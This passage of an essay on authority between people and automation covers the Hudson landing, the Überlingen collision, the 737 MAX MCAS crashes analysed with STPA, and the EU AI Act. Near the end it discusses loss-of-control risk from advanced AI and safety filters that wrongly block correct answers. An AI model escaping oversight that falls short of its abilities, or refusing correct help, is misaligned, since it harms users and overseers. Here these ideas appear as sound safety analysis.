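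Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots try to exceed a limit 100 times, 95 times by mistake and five times because they need to. A mistaken attempt that succeeds leads to a crash 20% of the time, and refusing a necessary one leads to a crash 60% of the time. Hard limits would then result in three crashes, all among the pilots who needed to exceed the limit, while having no limits would result in 19, all among those who were mistaken. Heavier controls would lead to fewer crashes than hard limits if they deterred more than about 84% of the mistaken attempts and none of the necessary ones. A manufacturer could measure the actual deterrence rate in a simulator.

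US Airways Flight 1549 was an Airbus A320, so its captain flew within hard limits. Hou's slides use the landing on the Hudson as an example of a person moving from monitoring to deciding, but do not mention those limits. According to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010), the aircraft was flying slowly enough for its stall protection to be active from 150 feet down to the water. Below 100 feet the captain began pulling back to raise the nose and soften the landing, and in the last 50 feet he pulled the stick as far as it would go, but the protection logic weakened the effect of his inputs. At touchdown the wings met the air at an angle of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for that weight and configuration.

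The evidence on the limits is mixed. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose before touchdown. But the NTSB also pointed out that the same protection let the captain pull all the way back without any risk of stalling. Without it, a pilot would have had to judge how hard to pull, with no engines and only seconds left. The investigators recommended training rather than an override. They wanted airlines to teach pilots that the computers may weaken their inputs, which Airbus's training had left out.

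They also traced part of the trouble to the low speed, since a faster aircraft has more energy left to slow its descent at the end. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but its designers gave ground-proximity warnings priority over it. Fifteen of those sounded in the last 300 feet and probably suppressed the low-speed warning. Pilots who later tried the landing in a simulator, knowing what was coming, met Airbus's touchdown targets in only one of 12 attempts. It is uncertain whether the missing 3.5 degrees would have made the landing gentler.

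The captain chose to land on the river, and no machine overruled him, but computers determined how far the nose would rise. Hou's description fits the captain's choice better than it fits the computers' control of the nose. The flight is a good example of people and machines sharing control, but a pilot can hardly plan around the limits of his control if he doesn't know where they are.

### Two orders over Überlingen

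On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will meet. As the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains, at that height TCAS gives a first warning 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate these instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves.

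| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight had objected, "It says 'climb'." The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know TCAS had issued any instruction. He was managing the Zurich airspace alone while also handling a late arrival at another workstation.

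*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, concluded that the controller's order came too late to keep the required separation but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the report's further finding that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Either source of instructions would therefore have kept everyone alive on its own, and the aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

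No one could have predicted this from the level of automation, because TCAS was at the same level in both cockpits. Insisting on human authority also helps little when the pilot's best reason for rejecting the machine is another person's instruction.

The written rules also left it unclear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual called following the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. The rules of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, let pilots use their own judgement. The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should make the final decision, but added that in this situation a pilot "has no better basis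 for his decision" than TCAS.

A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and people on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency strengthened its rules after the two events. Pilots must not manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to, because the controller may not know about the instruction, whereas the other aircraft's computer has already taken it into account. FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar is less accurate than TCAS and updates more slowly, and that pilots who think they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one.

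Controllers have a matching duty. In August 2002, ICAO wrote to remind its member states that once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller "shall not attempt to modify the aircraft flight path" until the manoeuvre is over. This is close to the interaction-centred rule, because authority passes to the crew, who take their instructions from TCAS, for less than a minute and then returns to the controller.

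Pilots formally keep the final say. The amended version of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* still preserves their "best judgement and full authority". IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to follow the machine's instruction over a controller's unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who could see that a descent would take the aircraft into a mountain would be right to refuse. In ordinary cases, though, the rule settles the decision in advance, because the pilot doesn't have time to make it in the moment.

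The rule depends on crews everywhere following it. TCAS could reverse its instructions if one crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft had already moved at least 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft over Überlingen did not meet this condition because they were descending close together. Engineers later changed the logic to respond better to a crew that disobeys, which makes the rule safer.

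### A fighter aircraft that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because the forces drain blood from the brain. In 2014 the US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in its F-16s. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 the system rescued a student who had passed out during a training flight in Arizona, while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover.

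A system that asked before acting would have been useless to him and a nuisance to pilots who were awake. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres a second at an angle of 30 degrees, losing 125 metres of height each second. To give the pilot five seconds to answer, the computer would have to ask 625 metres higher up, where pilots often dive like this on purpose. The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. They required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way and to prevent collisions.

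All three paradigms can justify this design. The technology-centred case is that the computer is more reliable than an unconscious pilot, the human-centred case is that a conscious pilot can override it, and the interaction-centred case is that pilots know the terms before they take off. This advance knowledge makes the arrangement resemble instructions that a patient leaves for a time when he cannot speak for himself.

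A disoriented pilot who is sure he is climbing could still use the override and fly into the ground. The designers accepted that risk because the map might be wrong or a sensor might fail, and then only the pilot could correct the machine. If they had known that pilots used the override mistakenly far more often than correctly, they would have had the same reason as Airbus to remove it.

### Responsible without the means to decide

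A person who disagrees with a machine can be at fault whatever she does. In 1993, Larry Hirschhorn described this double bind at an American nuclear plant. After Three Mile Island, managers required the staff to follow written procedures word for word, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Staff could be blamed for following an unsuitable procedure, yet departing from it broke the rules. They were still responsible for running the plant but had lost much of the authority to decide how.

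The Tupolev's commander was in a similar position. Controllers' instructions are normally binding, and his manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, so when the controller and TCAS gave conflicting orders, he could not obey both. He had full formal authority, but it did not help him tell which order was right.

Penalties can discourage people from using the authority a rule gives them to overrule a machine. If a doctor is 60% sure that the software's recommendation is wrong, and the two possible mistakes would do equal harm, overruling it is better for the patient. But her hospital might treat a mistaken override three times as severely as a mistaken acceptance, because the software's recommendation makes acceptance look reasonable. Her expected penalty is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overruling and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting. Overruling is safer for her only if she is more than 75% sure, so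 when she is between 50% and 75% sure, she risks a larger penalty by doing what is better for the patient.

To have effective authority, a person needs relevant information, time to use it, an action that will take effect, and some assurance that a reasonable decision won't be held against her. These conditions are a minimum, because reviewers miss many errors even when nobody pressures them. If an organisation cannot provide them, it should hold whoever set her working conditions responsible for the outcome, not her.

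Air traffic controllers lose responsibility at about the same time as authority when an aircraft follows its onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Under ICAO's air traffic procedures, once the aircraft leaves its cleared path to do so, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft affected. The controller becomes responsible again when the conflict is over.

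After the Überlingen collision, the public and the courts disagreed about who was responsible. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's employer of negligent homicide. The BFU had found that management tolerated for years the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested.

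### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the human-centred rule. It requires developers to make high-risk systems that people can oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system in a safe state.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision first. Software at level 6 or 7 could comply if the doctor had a workable way to cancel or reverse an order. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

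An override button is easy to build, but a doctor who has only one minute to review each order can make little use of it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

In *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues complained that the terms in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which was not yet final, were too vague to test. Whether oversight is possible depends on the overseer's mental state as well as on the software. They also asked when control over an action becomes so remote that people can no longer take responsibility for it, or should no longer be able to. Article 14 does not answer this, because it is based on the assumption that designers can always provide a suitable way to intervene.

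These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Classes of AI in aviation

The Act mostly does not apply directly to civil aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own requirements. EASA's March 2024 guidance classifies AI systems by how they share work and authority with their users.

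| Class | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A, teaming by cooperation | Carries out tasks under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, teaming by collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under the user's supervision, towards a shared goal | Partial |
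| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts, and alerts a person if necessary | Limited |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA's scheme combines levels with stages, since the AI helps with analysis in class 1A and with the decision in 1B. The scheme also includes some coordination in class 2B, where the person and the AI are supposed to share an understanding of the situation and adjust their division of work as it changes. This is close to what interaction-centred designers want.

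In November 2025 EASA formally proposed requirements for trustworthy AI. The proposal concentrated on assistance and teaming and left advanced automation for later. Billings would have accepted the first three rows of the table, but the fourth departs from his principle that the pilot must be in command. A double bind could also arise most easily under "partial" authority, so an airline using such a system would need to know exactly which decisions the pilot can still make and answer for.

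### Human control of weapons

The AI Act also excludes military systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Puscas reports broad agreement that people must keep some control over such weapons, but much less on what that control consists of or which weapons to ban.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which refers specifically to critical decisions about lethal force. United States policy is looser, requiring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy the American wording by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. Supporters of meaningful control would also want to know how well she understood what the weapon would do, and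 whether she could still stop it.

The group's guiding principles of 2019 are compatible with both views, because they provide that interaction between people and machines may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. Puscas describes three widely accepted ways of exercising control. People can restrict the weapon itself, for example to certain types of target; restrict where and for how long it operates; or supervise it during use and intervene.

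The first two are powers to set rules, and the third is the power to veto or take back control. Suppose a commander limits a weapon to military vehicles within two square kilometres for one hour, after checking that no civilians are there. Forty minutes later an ambulance convoy drives in, and the weapon classifies it as military. Her restrictions do not protect the convoy. She can save it only if she can see what is happening and has a working link to the weapon.

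An enemy can jam that link, so a state that relies on supervision would have to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses contact. The weapon could return or stop attacking, which preserves human control but gives the enemy a simple way to disable it. If it keeps attacking, the commander may have to answer for attacks she could not see or stop. The group of experts is due to report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026.

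## Where errors come from, tested on the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

A court or an employer must know what caused an accident before deciding who is responsible for it. The cause that investigators identify depends partly on the model of error they start from. Three such models correspond roughly to the three design paradigms. Each offers an incomplete explanation of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

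### Three models of error

In the *component-failure* model, accidents happen because a part breaks or gives a wrong result. Engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each one can fail, and the effect and probability of each failure. They then improve the parts that matter most or add spares. If a pulse sensor on the ward came loose once every 500 hours, they might fit a second one and compare the two. Technology-centred designers tend to use this model and to treat the nurse as another part with a failure rate.

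According to the *mismatch* model, the human-centred account of error, accidents happen because a job demands more than people can give. Designers look for such demands by using task analysis to set out what each step requires, then watching users attempt the job.

In the *unsafe-interaction* model, parts that each work as specified can together cause an accident. Suppose the laboratory's computer sends a patient's blood result to the doctor who ordered the test, but she has gone home. The sepsis software raises no further warning because its records show that a doctor has already ordered a test. The night nurse sees no warning and looks after her other patients, so nobody reads the result.

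Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed this idea into the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP, which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. One controller can also control another. For example, a regulator controls a manufacturer through rules and approvals, and receives feedback that includes test results and accident reports.

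Analysts use a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, to look for hazards before an accident happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) divides it into four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. They draw the control structure, with every controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
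3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. They work out why a controller might act in that way, and change the design to prevent it.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when the system needs it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that the last step of the analysis may lead designers to introduce a new controller, such as an automatic warning for pilots who misjudge distances. They then have to repeat the analysis, because the warning could be unsafe too.

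### MCAS and the two flights

Much of what the public knows about the aircraft's design comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews.

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737. Because the 737 sits low on the ground, Boeing had to mount these engines further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, their thrust tended to push it up further, which could lead to a stall. In one required test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken where the rules require a smooth change. Engineers considered small metal vanes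 on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail.

MCAS responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS originally worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

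MCAS could also repeat the movement, and Boeing set no limit on the number of repetitions. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, a NASA-led analysis, that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, paused for five seconds, and started again if the reading was still high. At that rate, the original 0.6 degrees would take about two seconds and the new 2.5 degrees about nine. If nobody intervened, two activations could move the stabiliser by 5 degrees in about 24 seconds.

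Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation of MCAS. Its documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by 1.1 degrees. They described a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Boeing never gave this result to the FAA, which certifies aircraft in the United States, and no rule specifically required it to.

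Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. In 2013 its employees had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual, and the official who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

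On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes the flight from the pilots' point of view. As the aircraft began to lift off, the captain's control column started shaking to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking. Alerts appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, but the crew had to work out which side was right. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer had trouble finding it. The crew then retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS, a system neither pilot knew existed, to activate.

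The captain countered 21 activations with the electric trim switch under his thumb, each time returning the stabiliser to a safe position. He may not have been fully aware of how much he was correcting, and he did not mention the corrections when he handed control to the first officer. The first officer did not correct enough. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

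The FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots. Its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the next few decades if Boeing did not fix MCAS (Koenig, *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, 2019). The head of the FAA said the agency had believed the directive was enough (AIAA, *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee*, 2019).

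On 10 March 2019, the same fault began on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Its pilots should have known about MCAS by then, and they followed the directive by switching off the electric trim. Endsley's testimony to Congress, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (2019), uses the preliminary accident report to describe what followed. The pilots had to move the stabiliser by hand, which was very difficult because the engines were still at high power and the aircraft was flying so fast. They held the nose up by force for about two and a half minutes. They then switched the electric trim back on, presumably because they could not hold the column any longer, and MCAS reactivated. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total for the two accidents to 346 deaths. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

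### Three explanations of the same crashes

An engineer looking for component failures would start with the sensor. Both accidents began with false readings from one sensor, which MCAS did not compare with the other sensor's readings. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters. It assumes that a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000 and that the fleet makes 1,000 flights a day.

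| Arrangement | Crews that fail to recover | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 274 years |
| One sensor | 1 in 2 | 200 days |
| Two sensors compared, with unrelated faults | 1 in 2 | About 55,000 years |
| Two sensors compared, with 1 fault in 100 affecting both | 1 in 2 | About 55 years |

A second sensor greatly reduces the risk, but much less if one maintenance mistake can spoil both sensors. The assumption about the crew also matters, and it is the only difference between the first two rows. Endsley cites a NASA study that put the chance of a correct response at 86% in emergencies for which pilots were highly trained and 7% in those for which they were not. An analyst who used the 86% figure for a fault that no pilot had heard of would badly underestimate the risk, even if the arithmetic was correct.

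A human factors specialist would therefore examine the pilots' task. To recover, they had to ignore a shaking column and several misleading alerts, notice that the stabiliser was moving, and choose the right procedure in time. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabiliser from lowering the nose by pulling back on the column. This did not work on the MAX while MCAS was active, because Boeing had disabled the function so that MCAS could lower the nose while the pilot was pulling it up. Barshi and colleagues point out that the same pull could therefore have two different results, and that no display showed the pilot which to expect.

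The task also demanded too much strength. Endsley says the Lion Air pilots had to pull with more than 100 pounds of force, whereas US rules allow 10 pounds for prolonged control of the nose. In an FAA study she cites, 42% to 60% of women and 12% of men could not hold 10 pounds for five minutes.

Tests with ordinary pilots could have revealed these problems, but only if the tests included a sensor fault. MCAS would rarely activate in normal flight, so pilots could have spent weeks in a simulator without such a fault and noticed nothing wrong. US accident investigators found that Boeing had not simulated the specific failures that could cause a false activation, so it never saw the extra alerts those failures would produce.

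In the unsafe-interaction model, the central problem is that MCAS and the captain kept counteracting each other. MCAS lowered the nose because the reading was high, and the captain raised it again because the aircraft was descending. His corrections did not fix the false reading, so MCAS kept activating. Boeing had not programmed it to treat repeated corrections by the pilot as a sign that the reading might be wrong.

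### The case worked through STPA

The table applies the four types of unsafe action to MCAS, the pilots and the FAA. Every entry describes what happened, except the one about a real stall, the hazard MCAS was meant to prevent.

| Type | MCAS | Pilots | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | It gives no nose-down command as the aircraft nears a real stall | The Lion Air crew do not switch off the electric trim | Officials write no issue paper, a document for novel or difficult features, on MCAS |
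| Given when unsafe | It lowers the nose because of a false reading | The Ethiopian crew turn the electric trim back on while the sensor is still faulty | An official lets Boeing remove MCAS from the manual |
| Wrongly timed | It starts again after five seconds, before the crew understand the fault | The Ethiopian crew try to trim by hand when the aircraft is already too fast | The agency grounds the fleet only after the second crash |
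| Continued too long or stopped too soon | It repeats the command without limit | The Lion Air first officer does not hold the nose-up switch long enough | The agency hands final approval of a safety analysis covering MCAS to Boeing two months before certification |

Calling a controller's action "unsafe" doesn't mean the controller is to blame. In the last step of STPA, analysts ask why each controller acted as it did, and the usual answer in this case is missing feedback. The pilots had no display showing that MCAS was active. The FAA official who approved the change to the manual did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing had a record of the test pilot's slow reaction, but the officials who could have acted on that information did not have it.

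STPA's main advantage over the other two analyses is that it treats the regulator in the same way as the software. But it does not estimate how likely each hazard is. A full analysis of an airliner might produce hundreds of entries, and engineers would still need probabilities to decide which to fix first.

The three analyses lead to different remedies:

| Model | What it finds | What it tends to miss | What it would have changed |
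|---|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Reliance on one sensor | How crews would really respond | MCAS compares two sensors and stops if they disagree |
| Mismatch with human abilities | A hidden function, confusing alerts and excessive force | Faults that nobody includes in the tests | Clear displays, simulator training and a column that overrides MCAS |
| Unsafe interaction | Repeated commands against the pilots' corrections, and a redesign unknown to the official who approved the manual | How likely each hazard is | A limit on what MCAS can do, and a new review whenever that limit changes |

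Boeing's changes after the crashes drew on all three approaches. MCAS now compares two sensors and can activate only once each time they detect a high angle of attack, and Boeing agreed to put more information in the manuals and training. Any one of these changes might have prevented the Lion Air crash, but Boeing made them together, so no one can tell from the MAX's later safety record how much each contributes.

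The crashes are also an imperfect example of unsafe interaction, because a sensor failed. The collision over Überlingen is a clearer example because the anti-collision equipment on both aircraft worked. Specialists disagree about whether MCAS worked as specified. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, criticises two engineers who argued that the software met its requirements and that the remedy was to write better requirements. He points to Boeing's own rules that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's flying. MCAS seems to have met its detailed requirements but violated these broader ones. Engineers can easily miss such a conflict if they check the software only against the detailed requirements.

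### Neglected practice or an insufficient paradigm

Human factors specialists mostly see the crashes as a failure to practise human-centred design. In a 2019 article in The Conversation, a cognitive ergonomics specialist argued that the Lion Air pilots could not have had an accurate picture of a system nobody had described to them, and recommended putting people at the centre of design. Endsley, who testified for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, listed seven design principles that she said could have prevented the accidents. They included reliable automation, a user who is always in command, displays that show what the automation is doing, and alarms with only one meaning.

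Hou draws the opposite lesson in his lecture abstract for IEEE SMC, arguing from the crashes that work with AI needs a new design paradigm. MCAS followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so it was not AI in the usual sense. But it acted on its own and left the pilots to work out why, a problem that would be at least as hard with software that learns.

The evidence favours Endsley's account of the accidents. Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS failures but dropped it, withheld a worrying test result and removed MCAS from the manual. A team following human-centred design would have done the opposite in each case. The accidents therefore cannot show that human-centred design is insufficient, because Boeing did not follow it. Boeing also departed from its own version of the human-centred rule, a published philosophy that pilots can always override the automation.

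Endsley's account has weaknesses too. She represented a profession that would gain work and influence if Congress accepted her argument, and she acknowledged that she did not know whether human factors engineers had worked on MCAS. Hou could also have proposed several of her principles, such as cross-checking the sensors and showing pilots what the automation is about to do, so the two disagree more about what to call the remedy than about what it should be.

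Hou could make a better argument from the limits of user testing. A team can test whether pilots recover from a false sensor reading only if somebody has thought of that fault, and STPA gives engineers a systematic way to look for it. But STPA is Leveson's method, and a human-centred team could use it to choose the faults for its tests. Boeing's engineers also thought of this fault without STPA. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. Six months later another wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider it a safety problem.

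Better evidence would have to come from other projects. Hou's case would be much stronger if researchers found several teams that had followed human-centred design thoroughly, including trials with simulated faults, but whose systems still had accidents caused by poor handovers of control between person and machine. Finding that nearly all such accidents came from teams that had skipped the trials would make Endsley's case much stronger instead.

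An experiment could also compare the methods directly. Researchers could disguise MCAS as an insulin pump that repeatedly lowers the dose based on one sensor's reading, so engineers would not recognise the case. Some teams would analyse the design with user trials, others with STPA and others with a list of component failures. For each method, the researchers would count how many teams found the danger and how many false alarms they raised, because a method that flags everything as dangerous is of little use to a manufacturer.

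Researchers could also test the remedies in a flight simulator. Suppose half of all crews recover from the original fault, and the researchers want to know whether a clear display raises this to 80%. They would need about 39 crews with the display and 39 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Further groups of crews could fly with a second sensor or a limit of one activation.

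### Hindsight and commercial pressure

The engineers' messages look like obvious warnings to anyone who knows about the crashes. Appicharla quotes the psychologist James Reason, who warned that hindsight tempts people into "a censorious frame of mind". Boeing's staff read those messages among thousands of others, most of which probably concerned problems that never hurt anyone. A fair investigator would also look at how the staff handled similar questions that proved harmless.

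Boeing could see some of the danger without hindsight. Years before either crash, it had written in its own documents that a slow pilot reaction would be catastrophic, and it repeated this six times between 2015 and 2018. It had also built a safer MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time, had limited power and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing therefore knew how to make MCAS safer without a new design paradigm.

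Commercial pressure helps to explain why Boeing did not use this knowledge on the MAX. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost the airlines money. This goal gave its team a reason not to discover that pilots needed the training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that such concerns seemed to have driven the effort to play down MCAS, though it could not tell whether Boeing had deliberately deceived people or shown poor judgment.

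The same committee found a similar pattern in Boeing's 787, whose lithium batteries caught fire in 2013. An FAA engineer had proposed a steel container for them, but FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing, which chose not to use one. The FAA required a container after the fires. This case did not involve pilots' interaction with automation, which suggests that part of the explanation lies in Boeing and the FAA as organisations, whatever paradigm their designers followed.

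Competitive pressure alone explains less than it seems to, because every aircraft manufacturer competes on cost and most new airliners do not have two crashes within five months. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare the MAX with projects that faced similar pressure and ended well. STAMP prompts investigators to consider this pressure. Appicharla quotes Leveson's complaint that competitive pressure is not an "event", so people who explain accidents as a chain of events can leave it out. But STAMP would not have given Boeing's managers a reason to delay a profitable aircraft. That would have required somebody with the authority to stop it, such as an FAA that had kept more of the certification work. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

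### Safety as a property of the deployed system

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied Leveson's ideas to the debate about AI. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. He objects that it defines safety mainly as a model's avoidance of harmful outputs, and concentrates on technical ways to achieve this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

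1. Whether an output causes harm depends on what people and other machines do with it.
2. What they do depends on the setting, including training, procedures and the organisation's goals.
3. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system in use, and nobody can establish it by testing the model alone.

Dobbe distinguishes safety from reliability, which engineers can measure in a single part. A reliable system can still be unsafe. Accurate face recognition, for example, can help a government persecute people. Safety also doesn't require every part to be reliable. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots get updated measurements and know how to respond.

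Suppose, for example, that two wards use the same sepsis software, which detects 80% of infections. On one ward, a nurse answers every warning within ten minutes. On the other, nobody is responsible for warnings at night, so 40% of the ward's warnings go unanswered until morning. The first ward acts promptly on 80% of infections and the second on only 48%, although a test of the model would give the same result for both.

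Developers still need to pay attention to the model. If it detected only 60% of infections, the second ward could reach 60% at most, even by answering every warning. A fault in a general-purpose model also spreads to every system that uses it. If 500 hospitals build on the same model, its developer may be able to correct the fault once, which would save each hospital from having to notice it and work around it. The 737 MAX also supports this reply, since a second sensor would have been a cheap and effective change to one part.

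Dobbe accepts that technical work can make models more reliable, but he calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". He has good reasons to worry, because such models are hard to understand and people use them for purposes that no designer analysed. For safety-critical work he would often prefer simpler models. But his conclusion is stronger than his argument allows. If judging a model safe requires knowing how people will use it, so does judging it unsafe. A general-purpose model that drafts letters for a nurse to check may be safer than a simple one that orders drugs.

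Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI systems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of a filter that checks a model's answers before users see them. The filter is meant as a safeguard, but it can also suppress correct answers. In STPA, this counts as an action given when it is unsafe. On the ward, a filter that blocked any advice containing an unusual dose would catch some dangerous errors but also block the right dose for an unusually heavy patient.

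*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk of people losing control of an advanced AI system. It derives two requirements from one of the hazards it examines. The first is that the safeguards and oversight around a model must always match or exceed its actual abilities and its freedom to act. The second is that if the model comes to exceed them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

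The March 2016 change to MCAS violated the first requirement. It raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the system still relied on one sensor, and pilots who did not know about MCAS still had to counter the effects of a false reading. A hospital could make the same mistake if an update let its sepsis software order drugs as well as blood tests, but nurses still reviewed its orders under the old procedure.

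These requirements come from an analysis on paper, which does not show that anyone can meet them. Boeing could state the limit of MCAS in degrees, but developers have no comparable figure for a general-purpose model. Dobbe notes that even the *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts, describes the abilities of such models as hard to estimate reliably. A hospital that adopted the rule would need its supplier to report every change in what the software can do, and would have to test for changes the supplier had not noticed.

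## One person supervising AI agents that work for hours

The supplier of a hospital's sepsis software may leave much of the programming to an AI agent. An agent is a language model that carries out long tasks using tools such as file editors and command lines. Suppose an engineer at the supplier types: "Stop the alert going off when a sensor is loose." The agent reads the existing program, rewrites parts of it, runs the tests and fixes what fails. Three hours later, it reports that it has finished.

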